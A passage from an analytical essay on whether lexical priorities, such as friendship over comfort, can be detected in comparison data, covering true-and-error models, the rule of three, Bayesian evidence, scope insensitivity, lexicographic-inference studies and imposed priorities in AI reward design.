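The researcher therefore needs to know which answers came from the same person. The simplest approach is to ask each rater the same question twice. In the group with 30% rule-followers, at 10,000 hours, about 29% will choose the friend both times, 69% will choose comfort both times, and 1.5% will change their answer. If every rater instead had a 30% chance of choosing the friend each time, about 42% would change their answer.

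Drawing a separate curve for each rater takes many more questions. Hess and colleagues observe that with few questions, more respondents will look as if they never trade, but that a long survey leads to inconsistent answers because respondents get tired or bored.

### Slips and real reversals

In the amount test, one sincere choice of comfort over the friend would count against a lexicographic rule, but an accidental one would not. Bradley-Terry fits treat the two alike. The *true-and-error model*, which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum developed, uses repeated questions to separate them. It assumes that each person has a fixed preference during a short session and reports it correctly except for occasional random errors. If someone gives two different answers to the same question in that session, with other questions in between, one answer must be an error.

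Let p be the share of raters who truly prefer the friend, and e the probability of an error, which must be below one half. Errors are independent of each other. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, gives the probabilities of the four possible patterns, which in the present example are:

- friend both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- comfort both times: pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²
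- friend, then comfort: e(1 − e)
- comfort, then friend: e(1 − e)

A rater who chooses comfort twice may truly prefer comfort and have made no errors, or truly prefer the friend and have made two. If e is the probability of an error on each answer, the share of raters who change their answer is 2e(1 − e) whatever they prefer, so that share gives e. The overall share choosing the friend is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, where p is the share who truly prefer the friend, so once e is known, this share gives p.

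*Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) gives two sets of invented figures that show how much this can matter. They are adapted here to 100 raters choosing twice between the friend and some amount of comfort.

| Answers | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Friend both times | 65 | 64 |
| One of each | 20 | 32 |
| Comfort both times | 15 | 4 |

Similar shares of answers favour comfort in the two groups, 25% in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2, but the groups differ in how much of that share is due to error. In Group 1, 2e(1 − e) = 0.20, so the error rate e is about 0.113. Solving 0.75 = 0.887p + 0.113(1 − p) then gives p ≈ 0.82, where p is the share of raters who truly prefer the friend. About 18% truly prefer comfort, so their reversals are real. In Group 2, 2e(1 − e) = 0.32, so e is 0.2, and 0.80 = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) gives p = 1. Errors alone explain every choice of comfort in this group,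 and everyone in it may truly prefer the friend.

The key evidence is the number of raters who choose comfort twice. With an error rate of 0.2, only 4% of people who prefer the friend will choose comfort twice by mistake. With a rate of 0.113, 1.3% will, which is too few to account for 15 raters in 100.

Real answers show the same pattern. Birnbaum twice asked 238 students to choose between a gamble with a 10% chance of $98 and otherwise $20, and one with a 10% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Of these students, 195 chose the first gamble both times, 16 chose the second both times, and 27 changed their answer. The model estimates an error rate of 6%. At that rate, about one student would have chosen the second gamble twice by mistake, so the model estimates that about 7% truly preferred it. If each answer were an independent draw with the group's overall probabilities, as in a Bradley-Terry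 model with one score per gamble, only about four students would have chosen the second gamble twice.

Fitting the model at each level of k gives a curve of true preferences with the errors removed. For the group with 30% rule-followers, it would estimate p at 100% for 10 hours of comfort and 30% for 10,000. Individual raters with saturating value are harder to interpret. If everyone is like the second rater, about 78% will choose the friend twice at 10,000 hours, 21% will change their answer and 1% will choose comfort twice. The model estimates a unanimous preference for the friend with an error rate of 11.6%. At 10 hours the estimated error rate would be only 0.9%. It would not rise under a lexicographic rule with a constant error rate, so the rise shows that the amount of comfort matters. At the steep trader's balance point of 5,000 hours, all four patterns are equally common. An error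 rate of one half fits this with any value of p, so the fit does not show which option she prefers.

The assumptions are partly testable. The model predicts that changes in the two directions are equally common, so it would fail if 20 raters in 100 moved from comfort to the friend and only 5 moved the other way. The assumption of a single error rate could also be wrong, since people who prefer comfort might make more or fewer mistakes than people who prefer the friend. Birnbaum allows for this with a second error rate, but then two answers to one question are not enough to determine p. In Group 1, any value from about 65% to 85% fits perfectly. A value of 100% still does not, so the data still show that some of the reversals are real, but not how many. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* examines simulated data that violate the assumptions that preferences are stable and that error rates do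 not depend on them. According to its full title, the analysis is robust to certain violations.

The model can also be fitted to one person over many sessions, with p as the share of sessions in which that person prefers the friend. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) asked participants each question twice in each of 30 sessions. Comparing the two answers within each session can separate a change of mind from wavering. Birnbaum imagines someone who answers the same question twice in each of 20 sessions, choosing one option both times in the first eight and the other both times in the last twelve. If the first option is the friend and the second is comfort, she chooses the friend 40% of the time overall, as a rater who is always unsure might. But she never contradicts herself within a session, and seems to have changed her mind once.

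"True" in this model means only that something systematic produced the answers. Birnbaum describes two participants in an earlier experiment who chose a plainly worse gamble 60 times out of 60, although their other answers were almost perfectly consistent. He suspects that they habitually looked for the "safe" option without comparing the prizes. A rater who picks whichever option mentions a friend, without reading the number of hours, would be just as consistent, and those answers would count in the model as a true preference for friendship at every amount of comfort.

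## How much can a finite set of comparisons prove?

Suppose a judge never makes mistakes and always prefers more comfort to less. If an hour with a friend outweighs any amount of comfort, she will refuse every amount offered in exchange for it. Choosing comfort even once would therefore refute that claim and prove the opposite one, that some amount of comfort outweighs the hour. A finite set of refusals cannot prove the first claim, because she might accept a larger amount than any she was offered. For the same reason, it cannot refute the second claim unless that claim sets an upper limit on how much comfort is needed to outweigh the hour.

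Claims about friendship in general are harder to settle. If the judge gives up one hour of friendship, ten hours might still have priority, and if she gives up ten, a thousand might. No reversal can therefore refute weak superiority.

| Claim | Can a finite set of choices refute it? | Can it prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong superiority | Yes | No |
| One hour of friendship outweighs any amount of comfort | Yes | No |
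| Weak superiority | No | No |
| Archimedean property | No | No |
| 10,000 hours of comfort outweigh one hour of friendship | Yes | Yes |

Assuming independence would change the third row. Weak superiority would then imply strong superiority, by Jensen's result, so one reversal would refute both. But defenders of saturating value reject independence.

A finite set of comparisons can refute a lexicographic order as easily as it can refute strong superiority, but it cannot prove either. For a lexicographic order, this is because Kohli and Jedidi's condition on weights guarantees that any finite record of lexicographic choices also fits some steep trade-off.

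### The rule of three

Real judges make mistakes, so a researcher has to estimate how often they choose comfort. Suppose that at some amount they do so with probability r, independently in each comparison. The probability of no reversals in n comparisons is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n comparisons without a reversal, the researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the reversal rate is below about 3/n.

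Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reading reports in which more than 30 patients had an operation and none had complications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a new policy that has harmed none of 100 patients but could still carry a risk as high as 3%.

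For 300 comparisons without a reversal, the upper bound on the reversal rate is 1%. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same data gives no finite estimate of friendship's lead, but the bound implies a lead of at least 4.6. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 comparisons without a reversal.

The bound applies only to the amount of comfort the judges were offered. The steep trader described earlier, who is equally likely to choose the friend or the comfort at 5,000 hours, picks ten hours of comfort over the friend 0.7% of the time. She has about a 13% chance of choosing the friend in all 300 comparisons at ten hours, yet at 10,000 hours she almost always takes the comfort.

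The bound therefore depends on how the researcher distributes the comparisons. With 50 comparisons at each of six amounts and no reversals, the bound at the largest amount is 6%. If all 300 comparisons use the largest amount and there are still no reversals, the bound falls to 1%. The 1% bound also holds at every smaller amount, as long as offering more comfort never makes judges less likely to choose it.

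Independence between answers matters too. Suppose ten people answer 30 questions each, and each person always gives the same answer. The 300 answers then contain only ten independent observations about the population. The rule of three is too rough for so few observations, but the exact calculation gives a bound of 26%.

### Weighing priority against a trade-off

A clean record can make priority more probable but cannot prove it. The less likely that record would be if the judge did make a trade-off, the more it raises the probability of priority. The calculation is simple for a judge who makes no mistakes.

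Suppose that, if she makes a trade-off, one hour of friendship is worth between 1 and 1,000,000 hours of comfort to her. A researcher who has no idea where in this range the rate falls might spread the probability evenly over powers of ten, so that each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, has a probability of one sixth.

Under a trade-off, the judge refuses 1,000 hours only if her exchange rate is above 1,000, which has a probability of three sixths. She would be certain to refuse under priority, so the refusal is twice as probable under priority as under a trade-off. This ratio is called the *Bayes factor*. If she also refuses 100,000 hours, only the last sixth of the probability remains, and the factor rises to 6. Refusals of smaller amounts add nothing, because a refusal of 100,000 hours already implies them.

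Someone who began with even odds would now give priority a probability of 86%, and someone who began at 1% would give it just under 6%. A single reversal would reduce both probabilities to zero for that hour of friendship. If the judge presses the wrong button 1% of the time, a reversal is still much stronger evidence than a refusal. At 1,000 hours, one refusal favours priority by a factor of 2, while one reversal favours a trade-off by a factor of 50.

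The factor of 6 depends heavily on the upper limit of a million hours, which the researcher chose. The same even spread with other limits gives these factors in favour of priority:

| Highest possible exchange rate | No reversal up to 1,000 hours | No reversal up to 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.5 | No limit |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 trillion | 1.33 | 1.71 |

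As the limit rises, each factor approaches 1, the value at which the refusals are no evidence. In the top right cell, the judge has refused an amount that would have outweighed the hour at any exchange rate the researcher thought possible. This leaves priority as the sole remaining explanation, but only because the researcher ruled out higher rates in advance.

Evidence for priority need not be weak just because the prior over rates has no upper limit. Suppose rates between 1 and 10 have a probability of one half, and each further tenfold range is half as probable as the one before. A refusal at 1,000 hours then favours priority by a factor of 8, and one at 100,000 hours by a factor of 32. The strength of the evidence depends on how much prior probability lies above the largest amount refused.

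A researcher needs some reason for putting little probability there. The length of a human life does not provide one, because it limits how much comfort a person can have, not the rate at which she would trade it. Mill restricted the claim to amounts that fit into a life. A judge who makes no errors could prove that version by refusing the largest such amount, but only because it is weaker than the unrestricted claim.

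Evidence from other goods would be a better reason. Suppose a researcher has measured the exchange rates for fifty comparable pairs of goods and found none above 1,000. If friendship and comfort resemble those pairs whenever people trade them at all, the rule of three suggests a probability of at most about 6% for a rate above 1,000. A refusal at 1,000 hours would then favour priority by a factor of about 17 or more, instead of 2. But the fifty pairs must include any for which judges never switched, rather than dropping them as "no rate found", because those are the cases in which the rate might be enormous.

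### The Archimedean axiom in measurement theory

Measurement theory has a similar problem even with physical quantities. To measure a long rod with a short one, we lay copies of the short rod end to end and count how many it takes to pass the long one. We assume that some number of copies will be enough, which is an Archimedean axiom. Finding that a thousand copies fall short does not contradict the axiom, since two thousand might reach.

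In *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, the decision theorist Peter Wakker (1988) considers theories in which the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. He calls the Archimedean axiom in such theories "purely technical", meaning that observations can neither verify nor falsify it. One common way to build such a theory is to assume *continuity*, roughly, that very small changes in a bundle never cause a sudden jump in its ranking. Another is to replace continuity with the Archimedean axiom and *solvability*, which says that if a bundle is better than some target with a lot of one good and worse with a little, some amount in between makes the two exactly equal. By analogy with a theorem in *On the empirical status of axioms in theories of fundamental measurement* (Fagot, Adams and Robinson, 1970), Wakker concludes that the Archimedean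 axiom captures at least part of what is untestable in continuity.

However, he warns that conditions which no data can refute one at a time may still be refutable together. His example has three goods, which could be friendship, comfort and music, each at a low, middle or high level. Suppose the music is the same throughout, and a judge reports the following:

- Low friendship with middle comfort is exactly as good as middle friendship with low comfort.
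- High friendship with low comfort is exactly as good as low friendship with high comfort.
- High friendship with middle comfort is better than middle friendship with high comfort.

If the judge's values are additive, her first two reports give two equations. Adding these equations and cancelling the low levels shows that the two bundles in the third report must be equally good. She denies this, so her values are not additive. Yet even her complete ranking of all 27 possible bundles need not violate transitivity or independence, and no ranking of 27 bundles can violate continuity by itself. When amounts vary continuously and all three goods matter, transitivity, completeness, independence and continuity together guarantee additive values. A researcher who is sure of transitivity, completeness and independence can therefore conclude from a finite record that continuity fails.

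This strategy does not help detect a lexicographic order, since some weighted sum always fits any finite set of comparisons from a lexicographic judge. Wakker mentions, however, a 1985 example by Louis Narens in which an Archimedean axiom adds observable consequences to other axioms. Whether the axiom is testable therefore depends on what else one assumes.

The axiom in additive theories also differs from the Archimedean property of goods, because it concerns steps of equal value rather than amounts such as hours. It rules out only an endless series of equal steps that never passes a fixed level. The halving figures satisfy it, since the value of comfort stays below 4 and so can rise by fewer than four steps of one unit each. Yet under the same figures, no number of hours of comfort outweighs an hour of friendship. Evidence for the axiom would therefore not be evidence against a priority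 between amounts.

Researchers may still have good reasons to give up the axiom. After enough failed searches for a reversal, it may be more sensible to stop searching, especially if a theory with priority is simpler and predicts other choices better. Sometimes they can also inspect the rule behind the choices. If a computer program sorts bundles by friendship and uses comfort only to break ties, its code shows that friendship has lexical priority, which no finite list of its choices could prove.

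### Amounts that people cannot picture

The Bayesian calculation assumes that a judge who refuses 100,000 hours of comfort has understood the offer. 100,000 hours is more than eleven years of unbroken comfort, and a million hours is about 114 years. Judges may treat both amounts as "a great deal of comfort" and give the same answer to each.

The best-known evidence for this kind of *scope insensitivity* comes from surveys about protecting nature. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked separate groups how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl. According to Desvousges, the groups gave "essentially the same answer".

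The researchers excluded 350 of the survey's 1,205 responses, including 206 that did not state a number and 95 zeros that they interpreted as protests. They report that two other ways of screening the answers made no substantive difference. Exxon funded the work after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, when it faced possible damage claims based on surveys of this type. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test and that the result surprised him.

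People might pay the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 because they care a great deal about the first 2,000 and hardly at all about the next 198,000, rather than because they can't imagine the larger number. A flat curve for comfort could likewise reflect either a genuine priority or a limit on what raters can picture.

Surveys of this type also produce flat curves where the true curve must fall. Kevin Boyle, one of the Desvousges team, describes this problem, called "fat tails", in his foreword to the 2010 edition. When a survey asks people whether they would pay a stated sum, the share who agree can level off well above zero as the sum rises. The true share must eventually fall to zero, because willingness to pay cannot exceed a person's income. Researchers who took such a curve at face value would conclude that some people would give up any amount of money for the environment.

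Suppose raters treat every amount above 10,000 hours as if it were 10,000. In the earlier example with a limit of a million, a refusal at 100,000 hours then favours priority by a factor of 3 instead of 6, and larger offers will not raise that factor.

One remedy is to show people several amounts together. Boyle notes that the bird survey gave each person only one number, while shoppers can usually compare alternatives. He cites a study by Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato in which people who chose between options with different levels responded more to quantity than people in a parallel survey of the older type. If raters shown 1,000 and 100,000 hours side by side would give up much more for the larger amount, saturation is a poor explanation of their earlier flat answers. Merely preferring the larger amount is not enough, because raters can do that just by seeing which number is bigger.

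Smaller units may also help. Most people can picture a minute with a friend and 83 hours of comfort better than an hour with a friend and 5,000 hours of comfort, although the ratio is almost the same. A researcher could even give people what they choose, which is impossible with a million hours. But if comfort saturates, a reversal at one minute doesn't show that there would be one at one hour.

The evidence on real stakes concerns a different error, which is that people overstate what they would pay. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones and found a median overstatement of 35%. Real payments could correct this without making people more sensitive to the difference between 2,000 birds and 200,000.

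A control pair would test the raters' grasp of large amounts more directly. The researcher could replace the friend with a good that nobody believes has priority over comfort, such as a night in a slightly better hotel, and compare it with the same numbers of hours of comfort. If raters also choose the hotel night over a million hours of comfort, their refusals in the friendship comparison are no evidence of priority.

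## Can models built for lexicographic rules find them in comparison data?

A lexicographic judge considers one attribute at a time, so a researcher can try to recover the order of the attributes from the judge's choices. This is easiest when the attributes are known, such as the amounts of friendship, music and comfort in each bundle.

Kohli and Jedidi use a *greedy algorithm*, which chooses the attribute that looks best at each step and never revises earlier choices. For each attribute, it counts contradictions, which are comparisons in which the losing option had more of that attribute than the winner. The attribute with the fewest contradictions ranks first and settles every comparison in which the two options differ on it. The algorithm then repeats the count for the remaining attributes, using only comparisons that are still tied.

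Suppose a judge makes these four choices between bundles of (friendship, music, comfort):

| Winner | Loser | Friendship | Music | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 2) | supports | contradicts | contradicts |
| (1, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 1) | supports | contradicts | supports |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | tie | supports | contradicts |
| (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | tie | tie | supports |

Friendship contradicts none of the choices, and music and comfort contradict two each, so friendship comes first. Friendship doesn't decide the last two choices. Music contradicts neither of them and comfort contradicts one, so music comes second and comfort third. This order reproduces all four choices.

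Kohli and Jedidi prove that if some order reproduces every choice, the algorithm finds one that does, though there may be several. If the judge had made only the first and last of these choices, the order friendship, comfort, music would have fitted equally well.

The algorithm can go wrong when judges make mistakes. Suppose the chosen option offers less friendship but more music in two choices. In three others, it offers the same friendship but less music, and in all the rest it offers more of both. The algorithm puts friendship first because friendship contradicts two choices and music contradicts three. That order gets all five of those choices wrong, while putting music first gets only three wrong.

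Trying every order would avoid this problem, but 16 attributes have about 21 trillion orders. *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) describes a faster method. The number of new contradictions an attribute adds depends on which attributes come before it but not on their order, because they leave the same comparisons tied in any order. A computer can therefore find the best order for each small set of attributes and build up to larger sets. Sixteen yes-or-no attributes form only 65,536 sets, and the calculation took under two seconds per person. The paper estimates that an exhaustive search would have taken 14 years.

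### Laptops

Kohli and Jedidi looked for lexicographic rules in pairwise comparisons derived from laptop ratings. In 2001, they had 69 MBA students at a university on the US East Coast rate 16 imaginary laptops from 1 to 100, which gives up to 120 comparisons per student. The laptops differed in price ($1,999 to $2,895), memory, brand (Dell, Compaq or none), processor speed and hard drive.

They allowed for two variants of the standard rule. In a *satisficing* rule, some levels of an attribute count as equal. One student sorted the laptops by speed, then memory, then whether they had a brand at all, and was indifferent between Dell and Compaq. In a *binary* rule, a person considers the levels of an attribute separately and can return to the attribute later. Another student put every Dell first, then sorted by price, and then preferred a Compaq to an unbranded laptop at the same price. A fourth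 model combines both variants.

To choose a model for each student, Kohli and Jedidi first compared a linear model, which adds up a weight for each feature, with the most flexible lexicographic model. If the linear model reproduced significantly more comparisons, the student was counted as linear. Otherwise they chose the most restrictive lexicographic model that did not fit significantly worse than the flexible one. The results were as follows:

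| Model | Students | Comparisons reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 23 | 97% |
| Standard lexicographic | 14 | 90% |
| Satisficing | 28 | 94% |
| Binary | 3 | 94% |
| Binary and satisficing | 1 | 97% |

Two-thirds of the students (46 of 69) therefore got some lexicographic model, but only a fifth got the standard one.

The best linear model always fits at least as well as a lexicographic one, because with steep enough weights it can reproduce any lexicographic order over a finite number of levels. The argument for the lexicographic model is that it explains the choices about as well with less freedom to adapt to them. But a real difference in fit can easily go unnoticed in a small data set. For the 14 students with the standard model, the linear model reproduced about 93% of comparisons instead of 90%, a difference of three or four comparisons in 120.

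Kohli and Jedidi tested their procedure on simulated consumers whose rules they knew. It identified those with a standard lexicographic rule at least 95% of the time. But with eight attributes, 24 products and random errors in 20% of comparisons, it also wrongly assigned a lexicographic model to 65% of consumers who made trade-offs. This share fell to 35% with 32 products, 10% with 48 and zero with 64.

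The laptop study had only 16 products, fewer than any of the simulations. If all 69 students had made trade-offs and the procedure had misclassified 65% of them as lexicographic, it would have found about 45 lexicographic students, almost exactly the number it did find. That error rate is probably too pessimistic, because the students seem to have been more consistent than those simulated consumers. The linear model reproduced about 95% of the students' comparisons, against about 75% in the simulations with 20% error. In simulations with 5% error, 24 products and the same number of attributes as the laptop study (five), the procedure misclassified 15% of the consumers who made trade-offs. The rate for 16 products is unknown, but the study's estimate that two-thirds of students were lexicographic is likely to be too high.

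Predictive accuracy did not distinguish the lexicographic model from the linear one either. Kohli and Jedidi left out each laptop in turn and predicted how it would compare with the others. For the 46 students with a lexicographic model, that model was right about 89% of the time, and the linear model 88.5%.

How the linear model was fitted may also have mattered. Kohli and Jedidi used LINMAP, a program that minimises the total error in the scores rather than the number of wrong comparisons. When they gave it choices from an error-free lexicographic rule, it gave weight only to the first attribute. With errors added, it still weighted only one attribute in 53% of 160 simulations. Sorting the attributes by their linear weights was therefore a poor way to recover the true order, even though suitable linear weights always exist.

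Even a student who did follow a standard lexicographic rule has not shown a discontinuous priority, because the laptops differed in price by at most $896. Someone who always chose a Dell might still take an unbranded laptop if it were $2,000 cheaper. Kohli and Jedidi note that the order of attributes depends on the range of levels on offer, and that absurdly high prices could make a buyer reject some laptops on price before considering anything else.

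### Smartphones

Yee and colleagues asked 339 students to rank smartphones that varied in 16 yes-or-no attributes, such as flipping open or costing $499. Some students ranked all 32 phones, and others first picked the phones they would consider and ranked only those. After a short intelligence test, meant to clear their memories, all the students ranked two new sets of four phones, which gave the researchers 12 comparisons per person for testing their models.

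Their lexicographic model accepts or rejects phones on one attribute at a time. It reproduced 95.5% of the comparisons used to fit it, but predicted only 74.5% of new ones. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a person follows the rule, especially when there are so many possible orders to fit.

Yee and colleagues compared this model with two additive ones. One allowed weights of any size, and the other prevented any attribute from having more than four times the weight of another, which ruled out anything close to a lexicographic order. The lexicographic model predicted the new choices better than the restricted model for 56% of people and worse for 43%. It did at least as well as the unrestricted model, which averaged 74.3%, for 49% of people.

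The restricted comparison makes lexicographic rules look more common than the evidence warrants. A person who gives one attribute ten times the weight of another is making an ordinary trade-off, but the restricted model cannot represent her preferences either. Its predictions improved as Yee and colleagues raised the limit on the weights. This suggests that many people weighed the attributes very unequally, but it does not show that they refused to trade one for another.

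The lexicographic model beat the restricted one for 62% of the people who ranked all 32 phones but for only 50% of those who first narrowed them down. One explanation is that people simplify their choices when the task is tedious. But the full rankings also produced more comparisons per person, 496 instead of about 183, so the difference may partly reflect better estimates.

Yee and colleagues also reanalysed an older study in which 201 people had rated computers with 13 two-level features. The unrestricted additive model predicted 82.7% of the new comparisons, significantly more than the lexicographic model's 79.0%, while the restricted model predicted 66.4%. Neither study could test whether one good takes priority over every amount of another. A feature such as a flip design is either present or absent, and no buyer had the chance to accept a large enough quantity of something else in exchange.

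### Learning the attributes as well as their order

All these methods need a list of attributes to put in order, as does some recent work. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) defines a lexicographic model as a sequence of given variables, and a broader hierarchical model in which each place in the sequence can hold several variables. In one example, about a car crash, the number of humans saved matters most and dogs are irrelevant.

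A researcher may not know which attributes matter for many options, such as treatment plans or written answers. Hüyük and colleagues developed Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference (LORI), a method that learns several scores from the comparisons and ranks them by priority. To their knowledge, it was the first to learn ordered rewards of this general kind from preferences alone.

Each score works like the semiorder for hours of friendship described earlier, with its own threshold ε and consistency α. If A leads B by d on a score (with d negative when A is behind), then the probabilities for that score are:

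- A is clearly better: b = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(d − ε)))
- A is clearly worse: w = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(−d − ε)))
- the score does not separate them: t = 1 − b − w

With two scores, the probability of choosing A is

P(A beats B) = b₁ + t₁ × b₂

The first score can favour A, or it can fail to separate the options, in which case the choice depends on the second score. A third score would add the term t₁ × t₂ × b₃, and so on.

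With the earlier threshold of half an hour of friendship and consistency of 10, if A leads by a quarter of an hour, b₁ is 0.076 and t₁ is 0.924. A then wins only 7.6% of the time if B has far more comfort, but over 99.9% of the time if A does. When no score separates the options, neither wins under the formula, so the probabilities of choosing A and of choosing B can add up to less than 1.

With one score and a threshold of zero, LORI is the Bradley-Terry model. With two scores and thresholds above zero, it can represent preferences that no Bradley-Terry score can. Suppose differences of less than an hour of friendship hardly matter, and a judge compares three bundles of (friendship, comfort) in hours: A is (1, 4), B is (1.6, 2) and C is (2.2, 0). A beats B on comfort, and B beats C on comfort, but C beats A on friendship, because there the difference is 1.2 hours. With thresholds of one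 hour and a consistency of 10 for both goods, these choices have probabilities of 98%, 98% and 88%. (Hüyük and colleagues give an equivalent example with a consistency of 1 and report that each probability is above 50%, but their formula then gives only 48% for the first two.)

LORI was tested on simulated decisions about cancer treatment. The simulated expert prioritised getting the patient's average white blood cell count to 5 and, once it reached that level, preferred smaller tumours. After training on 1,000 comparisons, LORI predicted new ones with 92.4% accuracy (±2.7 percentage points over five runs), compared with 89.1% for a model with a single score.

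The comparison favoured LORI in two ways. The simulated choices came from LORI's own formula, and LORI's scores could level off, as the expert's concern for blood cells did at 5. The single score was a plain weighted sum, which cannot level off. Some of LORI's 3.3-point advantage may therefore come from this difference and not from the lexicographic order. A fairer test would have let the single score level off too.

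When the simulated expert instead used one weighted sum, LORI reached 96.9% and the single-score model 97.0%. LORI's extra flexibility therefore barely reduced its performance when there was no priority to find.

Lower priorities are harder to detect because few comparisons depend on them. In another simulation, choices depended on ten ordered scores, and LORI learned from 10,000 comparisons. Its predictions stopped improving after seven scores because the last three affected choices less than the noise did. A good that matters to a judge only when nine others are tied would be almost undetectable in data of this kind.

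### The 65-day threshold in liver allocation

Hüyük and colleagues reported that, for liver transplants in the United States, no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. Their data covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers from 2019. They treated each transplant as a preference for the recipient over the other waiting patients, which gave 2,450,718 comparisons. This is about 620 comparisons per liver, so the data contain far fewer independent decisions than comparisons.

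From each patient's need and benefit, both measured in days, LORI learned these two scores:

- first score = 0.0139 × need + 0.0001 × benefit
- second score = 0.0002 × need + 0.0562 × benefit

The threshold on the first score was 0.8944. Dividing it by the weight on need gives about 64 days, which Hüyük and colleagues report as 65. They conclude that above this limit the needier patient is guaranteed the liver.

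The model does not predict that the needier patient is guaranteed the liver. If we ignore the small weight on benefit in the first score and assume that the less needy patient would benefit far more, the formula gives the needier patient the liver 50% of the time when the difference in need is 64 days, 62% at 100 days, 87% at 200 and 96% at 300. The finding holds only in the sense of Mill's majority rule, that the needier patient gets the liver more often than not.

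The small weight on benefit weakens even this version. With a difference in need of 100 days, the needier patient's lead on the first score exceeds the threshold by about 0.5. Each extra day of benefit for the other patient reduces that lead by 0.0001, so the choice returns to even odds after about 5,000 extra days, or nearly 14 years. Because the published weight is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3,300 to 9,900 days. Beyond the threshold, each further day of need is worth about 139 days of benefit, which is a steep trade-off rather than a discontinuous priority. A caption in the paper uses the more cautious wording that compensation is "almost impossible".

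LORI could not have found an exact priority in the liver data in any case, because the fitting procedure used there adjusts the logarithm of each weight, which keeps every weight above zero, however small. If benefit has no upper limit, enough of it can always outweigh a given lead in need. LORI also learns a priority of one score over another, which is not a priority of one good over the other when both scores contain some of each good.

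The single-score model in the liver study was again linear, which is why it showed no such limit. But a single score in which benefit levels off could also produce a 64-day threshold. For example, let a patient's score be

0.0139 × need + 0.8944 × benefit / (benefit + 100)

The second term never reaches 0.8944, so no benefit can outweigh more than 64 days of need. If the needier patient would gain almost nothing and the other a very large amount, this score still gives the needier patient a 62% chance at a difference of 100 days. LORI gives the same probability without the small benefit weight. The main finding is therefore compatible with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

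The two models make different predictions when patients have equal need. If one patient would gain 500 days and another 2,000, LORI predicts that the second will be chosen about 74% of the time, while the saturating score predicts 53%. Comparisons between patients with similar need could show which model is more accurate. Hüyük and colleagues do not report how accurately LORI or their linear score predicted the liver decisions, so it is unclear how much better LORI explained them.

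Need could be expected to come first even without LORI's result, because the American system offers each liver according to a measure of how sick the patients are, without considering benefit. Clinicians may then decline the offer and wait for a liver that suits their patient better. Hüyük and colleagues point out that LORI's result agrees with this procedure. But the agreement mostly confirms a rule about who gets the first offer, and it is weak evidence about whether any clinician thinks that no benefit could outweigh a given difference in need.

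### Priorities that developers impose

Recent work on AI systems often uses ordered objectives without inferring the order from comparisons. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives a condition under which preferences about sequences of decisions require an ordered list of rewards. It also shows that with such a list, as with a single reward, there is a fixed policy that is best from every starting point. Such a policy may not exist when one reward is maximised subject to a limit on another. These results describe what follows from a priority but do not provide a way to find one in data.

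*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) combines learned scores with an imposed priority. It uses people's preferences to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. It then trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a deliberately pessimistic version of a set limit, and tests whether the trained model stays within the limit. Hüyük and colleagues regard such limits as a special case of lexicographic objectives, in which the second objective counts only once the first has reached a required level.

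The comparisons determine what counts as helpful or harmful, but the developers decide that no amount of helpfulness can make up for exceeding the limit on harm. The people who supplied the comparisons might have accepted slightly more harm for a much more helpful answer. Separate scores for helpfulness and harm cannot show whether they would have, because neither measures how much of one a person would give up for the other.

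An imposed priority can also fail to be lexicographic. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that trains a small language model to write research proposals. Another language model checks each proposal against nine items. Five are primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, such as writing and length. The reward is meant to put the primary items first. If a proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets.

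As printed, this formula often reverses the intended priority. A proposal that meets three primary items and all four secondary items gets a reward of 7, while one that meets all nine items gets 5. If the first proposal also met a fourth primary item, its reward would fall from 7 to 4.

Most first drafts were probably scored by the plain count of all nine items. In the published tests, the trained model's first drafts met about 1.5 primary items on average and its revised drafts about 3.2, which means many proposals fell short of the four needed for the other rule. A simple fix would be to give five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item. One more primary item would then outweigh all four secondary items, as Kohli and Jedidi's condition on weights requires.

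## Do people choose as a lexicographic rule predicts?

In the laptop and smartphone studies, a lexicographic rule and a steep trade-off fitted many people's choices about equally well. Psychologists have tested the two more sharply with choices between gambles for which they predict different answers. Most of these tests concern the lexicographic semiorder, which treats small differences as ties, because few people would let a difference of one cent settle a choice.

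Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that a lexicographic rule that ignores small differences can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose an employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but ignores IQ differences of three points or less, since the scores are unreliable. Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Ben has 123 and four years, and Carla has 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Carla for their greater experience, but prefers Carla to Ann because a six-point IQ difference is too large to ignore. No overall scores for the candidates can represent these preferences, since Ann's would have to be higher than Ben's, Ben's higher than Carla's, and Carla's higher than Ann's.

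### Tversky's gambles

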